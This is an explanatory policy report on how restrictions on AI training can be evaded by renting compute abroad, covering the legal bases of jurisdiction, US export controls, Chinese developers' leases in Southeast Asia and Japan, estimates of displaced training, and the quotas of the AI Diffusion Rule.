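# Offshore data centers and jurisdictional arbitrage in rented AI compute

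## How AI training is rented abroad and whose law can reach it

In offshore AI computing, a developer in one country uses processing power, known as compute, in another, usually over a network and for a fee. Developers train AI models on specialised chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Many developers rent the chips, which can be housed almost anywhere with enough electricity.

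A government that wants to limit frontier training, the training of models at or near the most capable level of their time, can set a training cap. This is a legal limit on how much compute a developer may use, or on who may train above a threshold. The government can most easily give orders to domestic cloud companies. Renting complicates regulation because a developer can take its work to a country where those orders have no force, a practice called jurisdictional arbitrage.

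When a government limits AI training through orders to its own cloud companies, how much of that training moves to rented chips in other countries? Which states have both a legal basis for stopping it there and the will to do so?

Most of the available evidence comes from US export controls, which aim to keep advanced computing away from Chinese companies but don't limit how much American developers can train. This evidence therefore applies only by analogy to a general cap on training.

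### Who does what in a rented cluster

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a "compute provider" as any firm that makes computing resources available for building or running AI. Developers rent from these firms because a large cluster has a high upfront cost, and the cost per chip falls with scale. The definition also includes companies that supply only themselves, as Meta largely does, because otherwise a developer could avoid rules on providers by calling its own data center an internal matter.

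The "provider" of rented AI compute can be several parties. A site owner holds the land and the building, and supplies power and cooling. A chip owner pays for the servers. A cloud operator runs the machines and sells time on them. The customer signs the contract and submits the work. The end user is whoever the work is for, which may be the customer, its parent company, or a client the cloud operator does not know about.

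These parties need not be from the same country. In one hypothetical chain, a Norwegian property company lets a hall to a Dutch cloud operator, which leases its servers from an Irish finance company and sells computing time to a Japanese subsidiary acting for an American parent. Mixed nationality is normal in practice. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States. Governments or companies from another country took part in 537 of them.

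A developer renting chips abroad reserves a block of them for a fixed period and receives remote credentials. It copies its training data and code to storage beside the chips and starts the job. The software saves the partly trained model at intervals, so a hardware failure sets the job back hours rather than weeks. The operator's technicians replace what breaks, and a billing system counts the chip-hours. At the end, the developer downloads the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and gives up access to the chips, without anything having passed through customs since the servers arrived.

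When separate companies export, own and use the equipment, the exporter who applies for a licence may have no contact with the end user. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), sensibly advises data centers that own equipment and lease it out to settle in the contract who gives exporters the information they need for a licence. The firm also summarises US guidance from May 2025, which lists as a warning sign a cloud company that cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

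### Why training can sit far away

The chips in a training run continually exchange large amounts of intermediate results, which is why Heim and colleagues said that, with 2024 technology, large runs needed their chips in one physical place. Much less data passes between the cluster and the developer, who sends in training data and gets back the weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, fill about two terabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second link can carry in under half an hour.

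Services that answer users in real time are another matter. Light in optical fibre needs more than a tenth of a second to go from California to Abu Dhabi and back, and a service that makes several such trips per answer feels slow. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) draws the contrast in these terms: inference, the computing that answers queries, is sensitive to delay and benefits from being near its users, while training runs depend far less on location. (The contrast is one of degree. Someone who waits a minute for a long piece of reasoning will not notice a tenth of a second, and when a developer runs inference for its own research there may be no user waiting at all.)

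A cap on training applies to a part of the AI business that is unusually easy to move. Even without a cap, companies already have reasons to train abroad. In parts of the United States, a grid connection takes years, and some counties have moratoriums on new data centers. Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and government funding.

Security and political risks also discourage developers from moving training abroad. A data center that holds frontier model weights is a target for thieves and spies, and a host state with a large share of a developer's capacity has leverage over the developer that would be hard to undo. Data centers can also be physically attacked. Brookings reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. A developer considering a move has to weigh these risks against what it would lose under the cap.

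### The bases of jurisdiction, applied to one rental

Suppose a US developer rents US-designed chips from an Emirati cloud company, in a data center in Abu Dhabi. The setting is realistic, since American and Emirati companies plan a very large AI campus there. Suppose also that Washington has capped training, and that the developer has gone to Abu Dhabi because its next run would break the cap at home. What could each government order, and whom? ("Abu Dhabi" stands here for the Emirati authorities in general.)

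A state can regulate a person, thing or act only if it has some link to it, which lawyers call a basis of jurisdiction. *Beyond Training* (2026) credits Hawkins and colleagues with distinguishing three levels of control over compute: the territory where it is located, the nationality of the provider, and the nationality of the chip vendor. Analyzing the Abu Dhabi rental requires two more, the nationality of the customer and access to a market.

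Abu Dhabi has the territorial advantage because the building, the power supply and the operator's staff are all within reach of Emirati inspectors and police. It could require a licence for large training runs, order the operator to hand over records, or cut the power. Brookings warns American companies that a host country's law may compel them to disclose data or alter operations.

The United States has a weaker territorial claim. Under the American legal restatement that Richardson and colleagues rely on, a state may regulate conduct on its territory and conduct that has substantial effects there. The developer's engineers presumably launch the run from an office in California, which is conduct on US soil. The United States could also claim jurisdiction over the Emirati cloud company based on effects, by arguing that a dangerous model trained in Abu Dhabi endangers Americans. A US court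 might accept that argument, but it is much less clear that the company would comply with the judgment.

The provider's nationality gives Washington no jurisdiction in this case, because the cloud company is Emirati. If Amazon ran the same data hall, Washington could order it to report the training run or refuse it, as it could in Virginia. States already use this basis. Richardson and colleagues point out that both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to answer government demands for data wherever the data is stored. Those laws also rest partly on the protective principle, which lets a state act against conduct abroad that threatens its security. Ordering a company to shut down a paying customer in another country is a bigger step than ordering it to produce data, but both orders rely on the company's nationality.

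The customer's nationality gives the US government its strongest legal reach, because the developer is an American company with American offices, bank accounts and staff. Congress could forbid it to train above the cap anywhere in the world, and punish it at home if it did. The Abu Dhabi rental is legal if the cap applies only to US cloud companies, but a violation if it applies to US developers. To go ahead with the rental in that case, the developer would have to hide it, run it through a foreign affiliate that the rule doesn't cover, or stop being an American company.

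The origin of the chips also gives the United States jurisdiction, because US export law applies to a chip for its whole life. The law's foreign direct product rules cover goods that foreign factories make with US technology, even if the goods never enter the United States. Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen such rules. General Prohibition 10 makes it illegal to use, store, finance or service a controlled item while knowing that it is tied to a violation. Penalties include fines, prison and the loss of export privileges. Export law is the American law with the most practical force over the Emirati cloud company, because the company will want more chips next year.

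In July 2026 the United States eased its export controls on the UAE. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* that the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 were among those that no longer needed licences for AI chips. The US government can attach conditions to a licence, such as audits or limits on who may log in. Without licences, it loses a routine way to set these conditions, although it can still write them into a company's approval or change the rules later.

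It can also change them for chips already installed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, did so in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that covers overseas data centers supplying large amounts of compute to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.

None of this stops the American developer in Abu Dhabi. Current US chip rules select customers by headquarters. Under BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the company itself is located elsewhere. US jurisdiction still rests on the chip, even when the rule covers Chinese companies outside China, and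 the headquarters test only determines which transactions need a licence. A training cap could use the same mechanism but select transactions by the size of the training run. That would be a new and far broader kind of export control.

The last basis for jurisdiction is access to a market. Washington could bar the sale in the United States of any model whose training exceeded the cap, wherever the training took place. The European Union's AI Act similarly imposes duties on models on its market. A sales ban would put more pressure on a developer that earns most of its money from American customers than a letter to the company that rents it computing power. But a developer could keep its best system for internal research, and the ban would not apply to it.

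### A legal claim and actual control

Richardson and colleagues distinguish between claiming jurisdiction and having control. Several governments can have valid claims over the same data center. Which of them controls it in practice depends on their power to enforce their claims, whether the company cooperates, and existing agreements between the states.

The Abu Dhabi rental shows the gap. Washington can threaten to cut off the Emirati cloud provider's future chips, but the installed ones keep running while the threat takes effect, and a training run may need only a few months. Abu Dhabi can stop the run in an afternoon, but it benefits from hosting and has no cap of its own to enforce.

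This is why so much of the literature focuses on operators. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers secure the models they host, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify what customers do, and enforce rules by cutting off access. Richardson and colleagues apply the last three roles to data centers abroad, where a government could act through an operator from its own country.

Monitoring by providers looks technically feasible, up to a point. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider could probably use the billing data and basic hardware measurements it already has to tell a large training run from large-scale inference and estimate the compute each consumed. It could not tell what data the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. They also list disguised workloads as an unsolved problem. A cap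 on total compute needs only the easier measurements, which is an advantage over more detailed rules.

The Emirati cloud provider would have a record of how many chips the American developer used and for how long. It would have to give that record to the Emirati government, but to the US government only if an agreement or a condition of receiving future chips required it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work may otherwise move to places with less oversight.

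In the sample that Richardson and colleagues assembled, US companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the investment value. Chinese operators accounted for 5% of the value and domestic operators for 11%. The researchers found no operator for the remaining 36%. Among projects with reported AI uses, US companies' share of the value was 56%.

They then combine the 48% with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's compute capacity stands on US soil:

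0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

By this estimate, the United States could claim jurisdiction, through territory or through operators, over about 76% of the world's compute. The researchers call the figure rough, and it is, because it treats money invested as a stand-in for compute and counts planned projects along with finished ones. It also assumes that American operators run 48% of all compute outside the United States, including in China, where public data are thin and American operators are rare. If China held 15 of the 46 percentage points outside the United States and had no American operators, and the 48% held for the rest, the total would drop to about 69%. There is also an error in the other direction, since some of the projects with no known operator will turn out to have American ones.

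Two further limits matter more for a training cap. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the big Gulf agreements. They also counted any company that ran a facility or provided cloud services in it as an operator, so Equinix, which mainly rents space and power for other firms' servers, is on the same list as Amazon. A company like Equinix can cut off its tenants' electricity but may know very little about what they compute.

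The Abu Dhabi rental is in an area that American operators do not cover. If export controls fail there, Richardson and colleagues see little to fall back on except agreements with other governments. Chip origin covers more projects than operator nationality does, since every AI project in the sample with information about its chips used US-designed ones.

### Measuring chips and measuring displacement

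Export rules need a number for how powerful a chip is. BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP. The official definition, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), starts from the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. It doubles that rate, because each step is one multiplication and one addition, and multiplies by the bit length of the numbers. Manufacturers' datasheets normally do the doubling already, so in practice:

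TPP = datasheet speed (trillions of operations per second) × bit length

Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800. The strictest class of control begins at 4,800, so one H100 is more than three times over the line. Multiplying by bit length makes chips comparable when they work at different precisions: 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give exactly 4,800. (Nvidia also advertises a speed about twice as high for calculations that skip zeros. BIS does not count it.)

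TPP measures a chip's speed, whereas a training cap would more likely limit the total number of arithmetic operations, usually counted in FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed for 90 days performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 32,500 H100s for the same period. It would be hard to use a cluster of that size without its operator noticing, but a government on another continent might not notice.

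What a cap achieves worldwide depends on how much training reappears elsewhere. The displacement fraction, *d*, is the training compute that a cap causes to appear abroad, divided by the training compute it removes at home. If the cap removes an amount *R* at home, then *dR* appears abroad, and the net reduction is:

*R* − *dR* = *R*(1 − *d*)

Suppose a US cap stops 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training, and developers respond by doing an extra 2 × 10^26 FLOP in Abu Dhabi. Then *d* is 0.4, and the world's training compute falls by 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 60% of what the cap removed in the United States. If *d* is 1, the cap moves training abroad without reducing the total. *d* can exceed 1, for instance if a developer that moves abroad finds cheap power and trains on a larger scale than it would have at home.

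By definition, *d* counts only the training abroad that the cap causes. Data centers are being built in the Gulf for reasons unrelated to any cap, so attributing all of their training to the cap would set *d* too high. If half of the Abu Dhabi training in the example would have happened there anyway, *d* is 0.2 and the net reduction is 4 × 10^26 FLOP. *d* also doesn't measure danger. A run that moves from a provider with reporting duties to one without them counts the same as any other run of its size, even though the government that wrote the cap now knows less about it.

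## Chinese developers renting Nvidia chips outside China

China is the best available evidence on whether training moves abroad when a government restricts it at home. Since October 2022, the United States has limited which AI chips companies may ship to China, and Chinese developers have responded partly by renting those chips in other countries. Journalists have documented several of these rentals, and analysts have tried to estimate the total.

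### What Chinese companies could not buy

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 estimate by the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the sequence of restrictions. Chinese companies could buy the A100, Nvidia's leading training chip of 2020, until October 2022. Nvidia then sold them the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS restricted both chips in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, calculated only about 15% as fast as the H200, its contemporary, but had high memory bandwidth, so it was much better at inference than at training. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million H20s, with the combined calculating speed of about 224,000 H100s.

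In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*). Some sales resumed later that year, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. BIS loosened the rules further in January 2026, when it began considering licences for the H200 case by case, according to an April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Blackwell chips, which Nvidia began shipping at the end of 2024, remained off limits.

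These rules governed where companies could ship chips and to whom. They generally left a Chinese company free to remotely use chips that somebody else had lawfully installed outside China. The first known users did this within the United States. Gardizy's *China's Nvidia Loophole* reported, citing two people with knowledge of the arrangement, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best chips there from Oracle.

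### The leases in Singapore and Malaysia

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest large language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. The story also ran in The Irish Times as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Its main sources, two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, said that offshore training had risen steadily since the H20 restriction in April. Companies typically leased capacity in data centers that non-Chinese firms owned and operated, an arrangement that complied with US export controls. The story mentions the two companies' model families, Qwen and Doubao, but does not identify the data center operators, give chip counts or specify which models were trained where. Neither company answered the newspaper's questions.

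That is decent evidence that leading Chinese developers trained abroad, but weaker evidence of why they did. The H20 was a poor training chip, so losing it mainly reduced Chinese companies' inference capacity. The loss could still have pushed training abroad if companies moved better chips in China over to inference, or concluded that no legal supply of Nvidia chips was safe. In the same months, Nvidia also began shipping Blackwell chips in volume, and the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that could have closed the rental market.

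Malaysia was also already importing large numbers of chips. Huang and Lin (2025), in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, cited Taiwanese trade figures showing that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024. Buyers must have ordered most of these processors before the H20 decision.

Oracle accounts for much of the growth. Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, credit ByteDance's business with Oracle for turning Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, into the world's second-largest AI hub. Because Oracle is an American company, the United States had a basis for regulating those rentals, but for years it chose not to.

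### Sixty hard drives

Huang and Lin also describe a training job for which four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. The engineers' employer, a Chinese AI developer which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The team had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, because big changes would be hard to make once the data had left the country. They went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

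The engineers flew because they expected an internet transfer to take months. Sending 80 terabytes takes about 18 hours at ten gigabits per second, but more than ten weeks at a hundred megabits per second. Their estimate therefore suggests that the connection out of China was poor, more than that training at a distance is difficult in general.

Renting through companies registered abroad can obscure a customer's nationality. The developer first rented through a Singaporean subsidiary, in July 2024. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors audited end users more strictly, the data center asked the developer to use a Malaysian entity instead, which the two companies thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

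This is one of the better-sourced cases because Huang and Lin relied on people involved in the work and on a corporate registry document, but they do not identify the owner of the servers. After the story appeared, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). The earlier bans on better training chips could have caused the trip, but the H20 restriction could not have, since it came a month later.

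### Indonesia, Malaysia again, and Japan

The ownership chain is clearest in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal traced 32 racks of Nvidia GB200 servers, holding about 2,300 Blackwell chips, to a data center in Jakarta. According to PC Gamer's summary, *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold the racks for around $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company that had already lined up INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, as the customer. The chips stayed in Jakarta and INF Tech used them remotely, although PC Gamer describes them as having made their way to China.

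INF Tech develops AI for finance and health. Lawyers considered the deal legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. But Inspur, a Chinese company on a US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company.

ByteDance's next Malaysian project was far larger. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) relays another Wall Street Journal story, based on people familiar with the matter, that Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, planned to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia for ByteDance. The deployment would use roughly 36,000 B200 chips and could cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani was again buying from Aivres. The House committee noted that Aolani's hardware had previously been worth about $100 million, so Aolani was expanding about twenty-five-fold for one customer. Nvidia raised no objection,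 according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Tencent had agreed the previous December to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

These clusters differ greatly in what they could train. The table below converts each to H100 equivalents, using ChinaTalk's ratio of about 2.5 H100s per B200 and applying the same ratio to INF Tech's chips. It also shows how long each cluster would take to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run with all its chips working together at 40% of peak speed. The figures for the hard-drive case assume eight H100s per server.

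| Renter and place | Provider | Chips | H100 equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia | Not identified | about 2,400 | 2,400 | 40 months |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | Indosat | about 2,300 | 5,750 | 17 months |
| Tencent, Japan | Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 | 37,500 | 11 weeks |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | Aolani | about 36,000 | 90,000 | 5 weeks |

The clusters in the hard-drive and Jakarta cases have attracted a lot of attention, but neither was big enough for frontier training. Tencent's and ByteDance's clusters were big enough, but the reporting on those deals covers only capacity under contract and doesn't establish what the companies trained abroad.

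Nearly all of this information comes from unnamed sources quoted in a few newspapers. The House committee repeated the Alibaba and ByteDance stories, but it cited press reports, so its findings don't independently confirm them. But the companies had little reason to hide legal contracts from their own suppliers, and separate newsrooms have described the same pattern for two years.

### Where Moonshot trained Kimi K3

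Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translated Chinese government statement with an introduction. The model scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking export controls. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the central claim that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a Blackwell product, and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models".

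Kratsios described two acts with different legal status. Selling GB300 servers to a company headquartered in China requires a US licence wherever the servers go. Renting time on another company's GB300s in Thailand was generally legal in July 2026. He said "likely" and referred to Moonshot's models in general. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Later reporting on Moonshot doesn't settle the matter. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg story about financing documents for 32 servers in Qingyang, in western China. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed to rent the servers for 432 million yuan (about $65 million) from their owner, a Beijing firm whose website describes it as a drone distributor. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the firm. Even if the documents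 are genuine, Moonshot signed the deal in August, after K3's release, so it did not train K3 on those servers.

Public evidence therefore supports a fairly modest conclusion: a senior US official believes that Moonshot used chips in Thailand, and probably for training. K3's quality is no guide to how many chips it took, particularly if Kratsios is right that Moonshot also trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation. (China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusation.)

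### The BIS review and the rush that followed

A few days after Kratsios's post, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese companies reach Nvidia chips overseas. Stanciuc (2026) describes the review in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, drawing on Bloomberg's August 7 account. The staff were compiling one list of countries whose black markets send restricted chips into China and another of countries hosting chips that Chinese firms use remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote use wasn't illegal. It was also unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts, since its powers had developed to control the movement of physical goods.

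The Remote Access Security Act would remove that doubt by giving the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November.

*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story from November 12 carried by AsiaOne, reported that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity outside China before the rules changed. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made a crackdown seem more likely. The scandal involved a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company already under scrutiny over Chinese customers. One major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in overseas capacity, other companies had contacted data centers, and smaller labs were considering doing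 the same. These were mostly inquiries and internal discussions, and the story gives no figure for capacity actually reserved.

Moonshot, too, had approached European data centers, mainly for inference, though it asked about training clusters as well, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. It later dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the same week that BIS announced its November rule on remote access, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

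A government planning a training cap should expect a similar rush. If it announces the cap long before enforcing it, developers can sign contracts abroad in the meantime. Investors reason the same way. Huang and Lin spoke to a director of a Malaysian family office who had put $5 million into a fund that leases AI servers, after being persuaded to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

### How much compute Chinese companies rent abroad

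ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies can remotely access about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges the analyst considers plausible. ChinaTalk set a range for each known project abroad, narrow for INF Tech, where reporters had a chip count, and wide for ByteDance's Oracle cluster in Johor. It added ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports. Finally, it applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is necessarily a guess, and ChinaTalk calls this part of its work "the mother of all uncertainties".

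The same article estimates that China has 904,000 H100 equivalents in domestically designed chips, 460,000 in legal imports and 452,000 in smuggled chips. Remote access is the largest category, at about 36% of the 2.8 million total. If the other three figures are correct, its share could be between a quarter and a half, given the range of the remote access estimate.

ChinaTalk checked the total with a second article, which estimated how much compute China's models would need for training and for serving users, and also reached about 2.8 million. This agreement offers limited support, because an estimate of demand can't show where the chips are and the article's author describes the method as involving "much more vibes-based guessing".

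King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated lower and upper bounds on the compute that Chinese companies rent. Her lower bound of 670,000 H100 equivalents is the sum of rentals that journalists and researchers have reported. For the upper bound, she started with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025, then removed sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which left 16 million. Subtracting the compute that American frontier labs use left 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million. This upper bound includes all the compute that Chinese companies could conceivably rent, even chips that other customers are using. King thinks the real figure is probably near the lower bound.

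Her lower bound and ChinaTalk's median are fairly close, but both depend heavily on the same press coverage, so both would be too low if reporters missed a set of contracts. They would be too high if planned clusters opened late or never opened.

Neither figure measures how much computing power is used for training. Alibaba and ByteDance also use Southeast Asian data centers to serve customers outside China, and they would presumably need some of that capacity regardless of US policy. ChinaTalk argues that network delay probably rules out large-scale training on the rented chips. That looks mistaken because training can run far from the developer, as one reader objected under the article. Training is instead limited because the chips are split among many separate clusters with different owners, so no single run can use them all.

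### What kept work in China

Chinese law requires some training to happen in China. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that Chinese technology companies may not move private data out of the country, so a company that wants to customise a model on a Chinese client's records has to do so in China. The rule matters less for the first and largest stage of training, which can use public text and images.

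Money and supply are harder limits. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's compute in contracts of five to seven years, a long commitment for a start-up whose access depends on U.S. rules. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a tour of Chinese AI companies in spring 2026, reports that compute shortages were still holding them back, years after they had begun renting abroad.

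The disputed Qingyang contract priced servers at about $2 million each, which Bloomberg estimated was roughly 350% above the going American rate. If Chinese developers really pay that much more for restricted chips at home, those who can arrange to rent abroad have a strong financial reason to do so.

Beijing prefers domestic chips. It has barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, according to The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), and in 2025 it discouraged large technology companies from buying advanced Nvidia chips. But domestic supply is small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. As a result, companies run more inference on Chinese chips but do most training on Nvidia's. A ban on foreign chips in data centers in China does not stop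 Chinese companies from renting them in Malaysia, and may encourage them to do so.

DeepSeek, the best-known developer to stay in China, did so because it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and worked closely with Huawei, which had a team of engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* cites a report from late 2025 that DeepSeek was also training on thousands of smuggled Blackwells. Smuggling is an alternative to renting, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

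### What carries over to a training cap

The Chinese case shows that training can move abroad. Despite the distance and unfamiliar legal systems, large developers placed valuable work on other companies' machines in foreign data centers, and found operators willing to spend billions of dollars to house it.

The available evidence isn't enough to calculate the displacement fraction, *d*. The numerator is the rented compute used for training that would otherwise have run in China. The denominator is the training compute that US controls kept out of China, which depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market. Suppose that 400,000 rented H100 equivalents do displaced training. Then *d* is 0.4 if the controls kept out training capacity worth 1 million H100s, and 0.1 if they kept out 4 million. Both denominators are invented, but the evidence can't rule out either.

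The two policies also restrict different things. The United States denied Chinese developers chips but did not forbid them to train models, so a developer could legally use chips it found in Johor. An American developer would be in much the same position under a cap that applied only to cloud companies in the United States, and would probably rent abroad much as ByteDance did. ByteDance's leases are weak evidence of how many companies would rent abroad if the cap applied to developers themselves and foreign leases were illegal.

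Beijing's attitude may matter most. China did not object to its companies training models abroad and had good reason to welcome the results. The Chinese government was not searching ByteDance's accounts for the Malaysian contracts, and its prosecutors took no interest in the four engineers who flew home with the model. A US government that wanted to enforce its cap would look for such contracts and for engineers bringing models home.

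Moonshot's cancelled deal in Indonesia is the best evidence that the law affects foreign rentals. The renter was Chinese and the data center was Indonesian, so the United States' only basis for jurisdiction was the origin of the chips. Moonshot still reportedly gave up the deal within days of the new rule. But this is a single deal, known from two unnamed sources, and Moonshot may since have found the same capacity somewhere less visible.

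## The AI Diffusion Rule: country quotas that were never enforced

The Chinese leases in Southeast Asia depended on a gap in US law, which required no licence to ship Nvidia's best chips to Malaysia or Indonesia if the buyer wasn't Chinese. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have closed much of this gap. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, but relaxed that requirement for some countries and companies.

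Earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips out of China. The new rule covered large numbers of chips everywhere else, because BIS wanted the clusters that train frontier models to be located in the United States or a short list of allied countries. The rule did not limit how much those countries' own companies could train there.

### Three tiers and a quota

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in the top tier could generally buy chips for use there without a licence if they first certified, among other things, that they would not rent the chips to companies from outside the top tier for training models above a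 set size.

The bottom tier was China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and BIS kept its existing strict rules for all of them. Every other country was in the middle tier, so India, Israel, Poland and Singapore were in the same tier as Yemen.

Each middle-tier country had the same quota, whatever its size: 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the quota in chips was:

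790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 H100s

BIS would normally approve licences up to that total and refuse them beyond it. A government that gave Washington security commitments about the chips could get up to double its quota, about 99,800 H100s. The rule's list of such countries was empty when the rule was published.

A quota of this size does not obviously rule out frontier training. If one operator had put all 49,900 chips in a single cluster and run them at 40% of peak speed, it could have trained a 10^26 FLOP model in about two months. BIS presumably expected many buyers to share each quota, and frontier models to need more compute by the time those buyers had installed the chips.

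### Approved operators

A country could also receive more chips than its quota. Data center companies could apply to become "validated end users", and chips sent to these approved operators did not count against the host country's quota, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Universal approval let companies headquartered in the top tier build in any country outside the bottom tier. National approval covered one company in one country and was also open to companies from the middle tier.

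| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 49,900 |
| Ordinary licences, after government commitments | up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 99,800 |
| National approval | 5.064 billion TPP per company per country in 2027 | 320,000 |
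| Universal approval | 7% of the company's own AI computing power per country | depends on the company |

The allowance for nationally approved companies started at 40,000 H100s in early 2025 and rose each quarter until 2027. BIS set it about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need. Since the allowance for late 2026 was 270,000 H100s, BIS apparently expected the most advanced models to need clusters of about that size by late 2025.

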